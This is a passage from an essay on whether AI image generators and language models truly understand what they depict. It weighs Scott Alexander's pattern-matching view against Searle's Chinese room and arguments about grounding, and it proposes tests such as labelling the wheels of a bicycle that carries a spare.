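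OpenAI has since replaced DALL·E 3, and its newer products plan a picture and render text far more reliably. They would probably label an ordinary bicycle better. But, as with the horse and the astronaut, success on a well-known prompt would prove less now than in 2022, especially if a language model did the reasoning in words. A bicycle with a spare wheel strapped to its back would be a better test. A system that uses the meaning of "rolls on the ground" would label only the two wheels the bicycle rides on, while one that merely connects the phrase with wheels would also label the spare.

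### A difference of degree or of kind

Scott Alexander, who won the bet about image generators, thinks such failures show only how far a system has come. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that systems progress from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and that when the patterns are as deep as those people can match, "we call that 'real understanding'". He admits this isn't quite right, because people are still much better at a certain kind of mental agency, but he considers that a large difference in degree.

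Alexander's main evidence is that critics have repeatedly named something AI could never do without real understanding, and AI has then done it through better pattern matching. This is a good reason to distrust the next such prediction, but a weaker reason to accept his definition, because he can count any success as deeper pattern matching, whatever goes on inside the model. The word "deeper" also needs explaining. The network that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly had matched a very precise pattern, but it didn't seem to have found the law behind the orbits. If "deeper" means closer to a general rule, then Alexander's view largely agrees with the view that understanding is a set of abilities.

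Searle would reject all of this. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English better than French and French better than German. But he insists that a computer has no understanding at all, like a car or an adding machine, rather than a partial understanding like his of German. His argument depends on the Chinese room, so anyone who accepts the systems reply has little reason to agree with him.

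A more persuasive case for a difference in kind starts from what training leaves out:

1. Understanding horses includes grasping that some things people say or show about them are false.
2. Training on captioned pictures rewards a good unicorn exactly as it rewards a good horse.
3. So no amount of this training teaches a network that horses exist and unicorns don't.

This argument doesn't depend on intuitions about what the man in the Chinese room would notice, and it also applies to larger models trained in the same way. It fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement that a state must be able to misrepresent the world. One reply is that captions label some pictures as photographs and others as fantasy art, so a network can learn that unicorns appear mostly in fantasy art. That is a fact about pictures, but most people also learned that unicorns don't exist from books and other people, without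 checking for themselves. If a product includes a language model, that model will have been trained on text stating that unicorns don't exist. A robot that reached for things would also detect that some of them weren't there.

So premise 3 seems right about a generator that learns only from captioned pictures, and it identifies a real difference between that generator and a person. But the difference comes from how the generator learned, and other training might remove it, so it doesn't support Searle's claim that every program is in the same position as an adding machine.

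### Where evidence could decide

The dispute between Marcus and Alexander is mostly about what systems will be able to do, so tests can settle much of it. Researchers could ask a system to draw many unfamiliar machines with spare wheels, detached pedals or disconnected chains, and to answer questions about how the machines would behave. They could also change the system's internal state for "wheel" and see whether both the drawing and the answer change. A change in only one would mean that the system has two separate skills, while a change in both would make it much harder to claim that what it draws is unrelated to what it can explain.

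Grounding is also partly open to evidence. Experiments can show which features of the world a state carries information about, and which of those features helped the state survive training. They can't show that this history makes the state about horses, because that depends on what it means for a state to be about something. Harnad could agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière on every fact about how a chatbot learned and still disagree with them about whether its words refer to anything.

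If a system passed the bicycle tests as reliably as a mechanic, some people would say that it understood bicycles and others would keep the word for beings that can ride them. As long as both groups expected the same behaviour from the system, they would disagree only about the word. The disagreement with Searle is also about the world, because he thinks that brains produce something that programs don't. But he assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so no test of what a system can draw or say could show that he is wrong.
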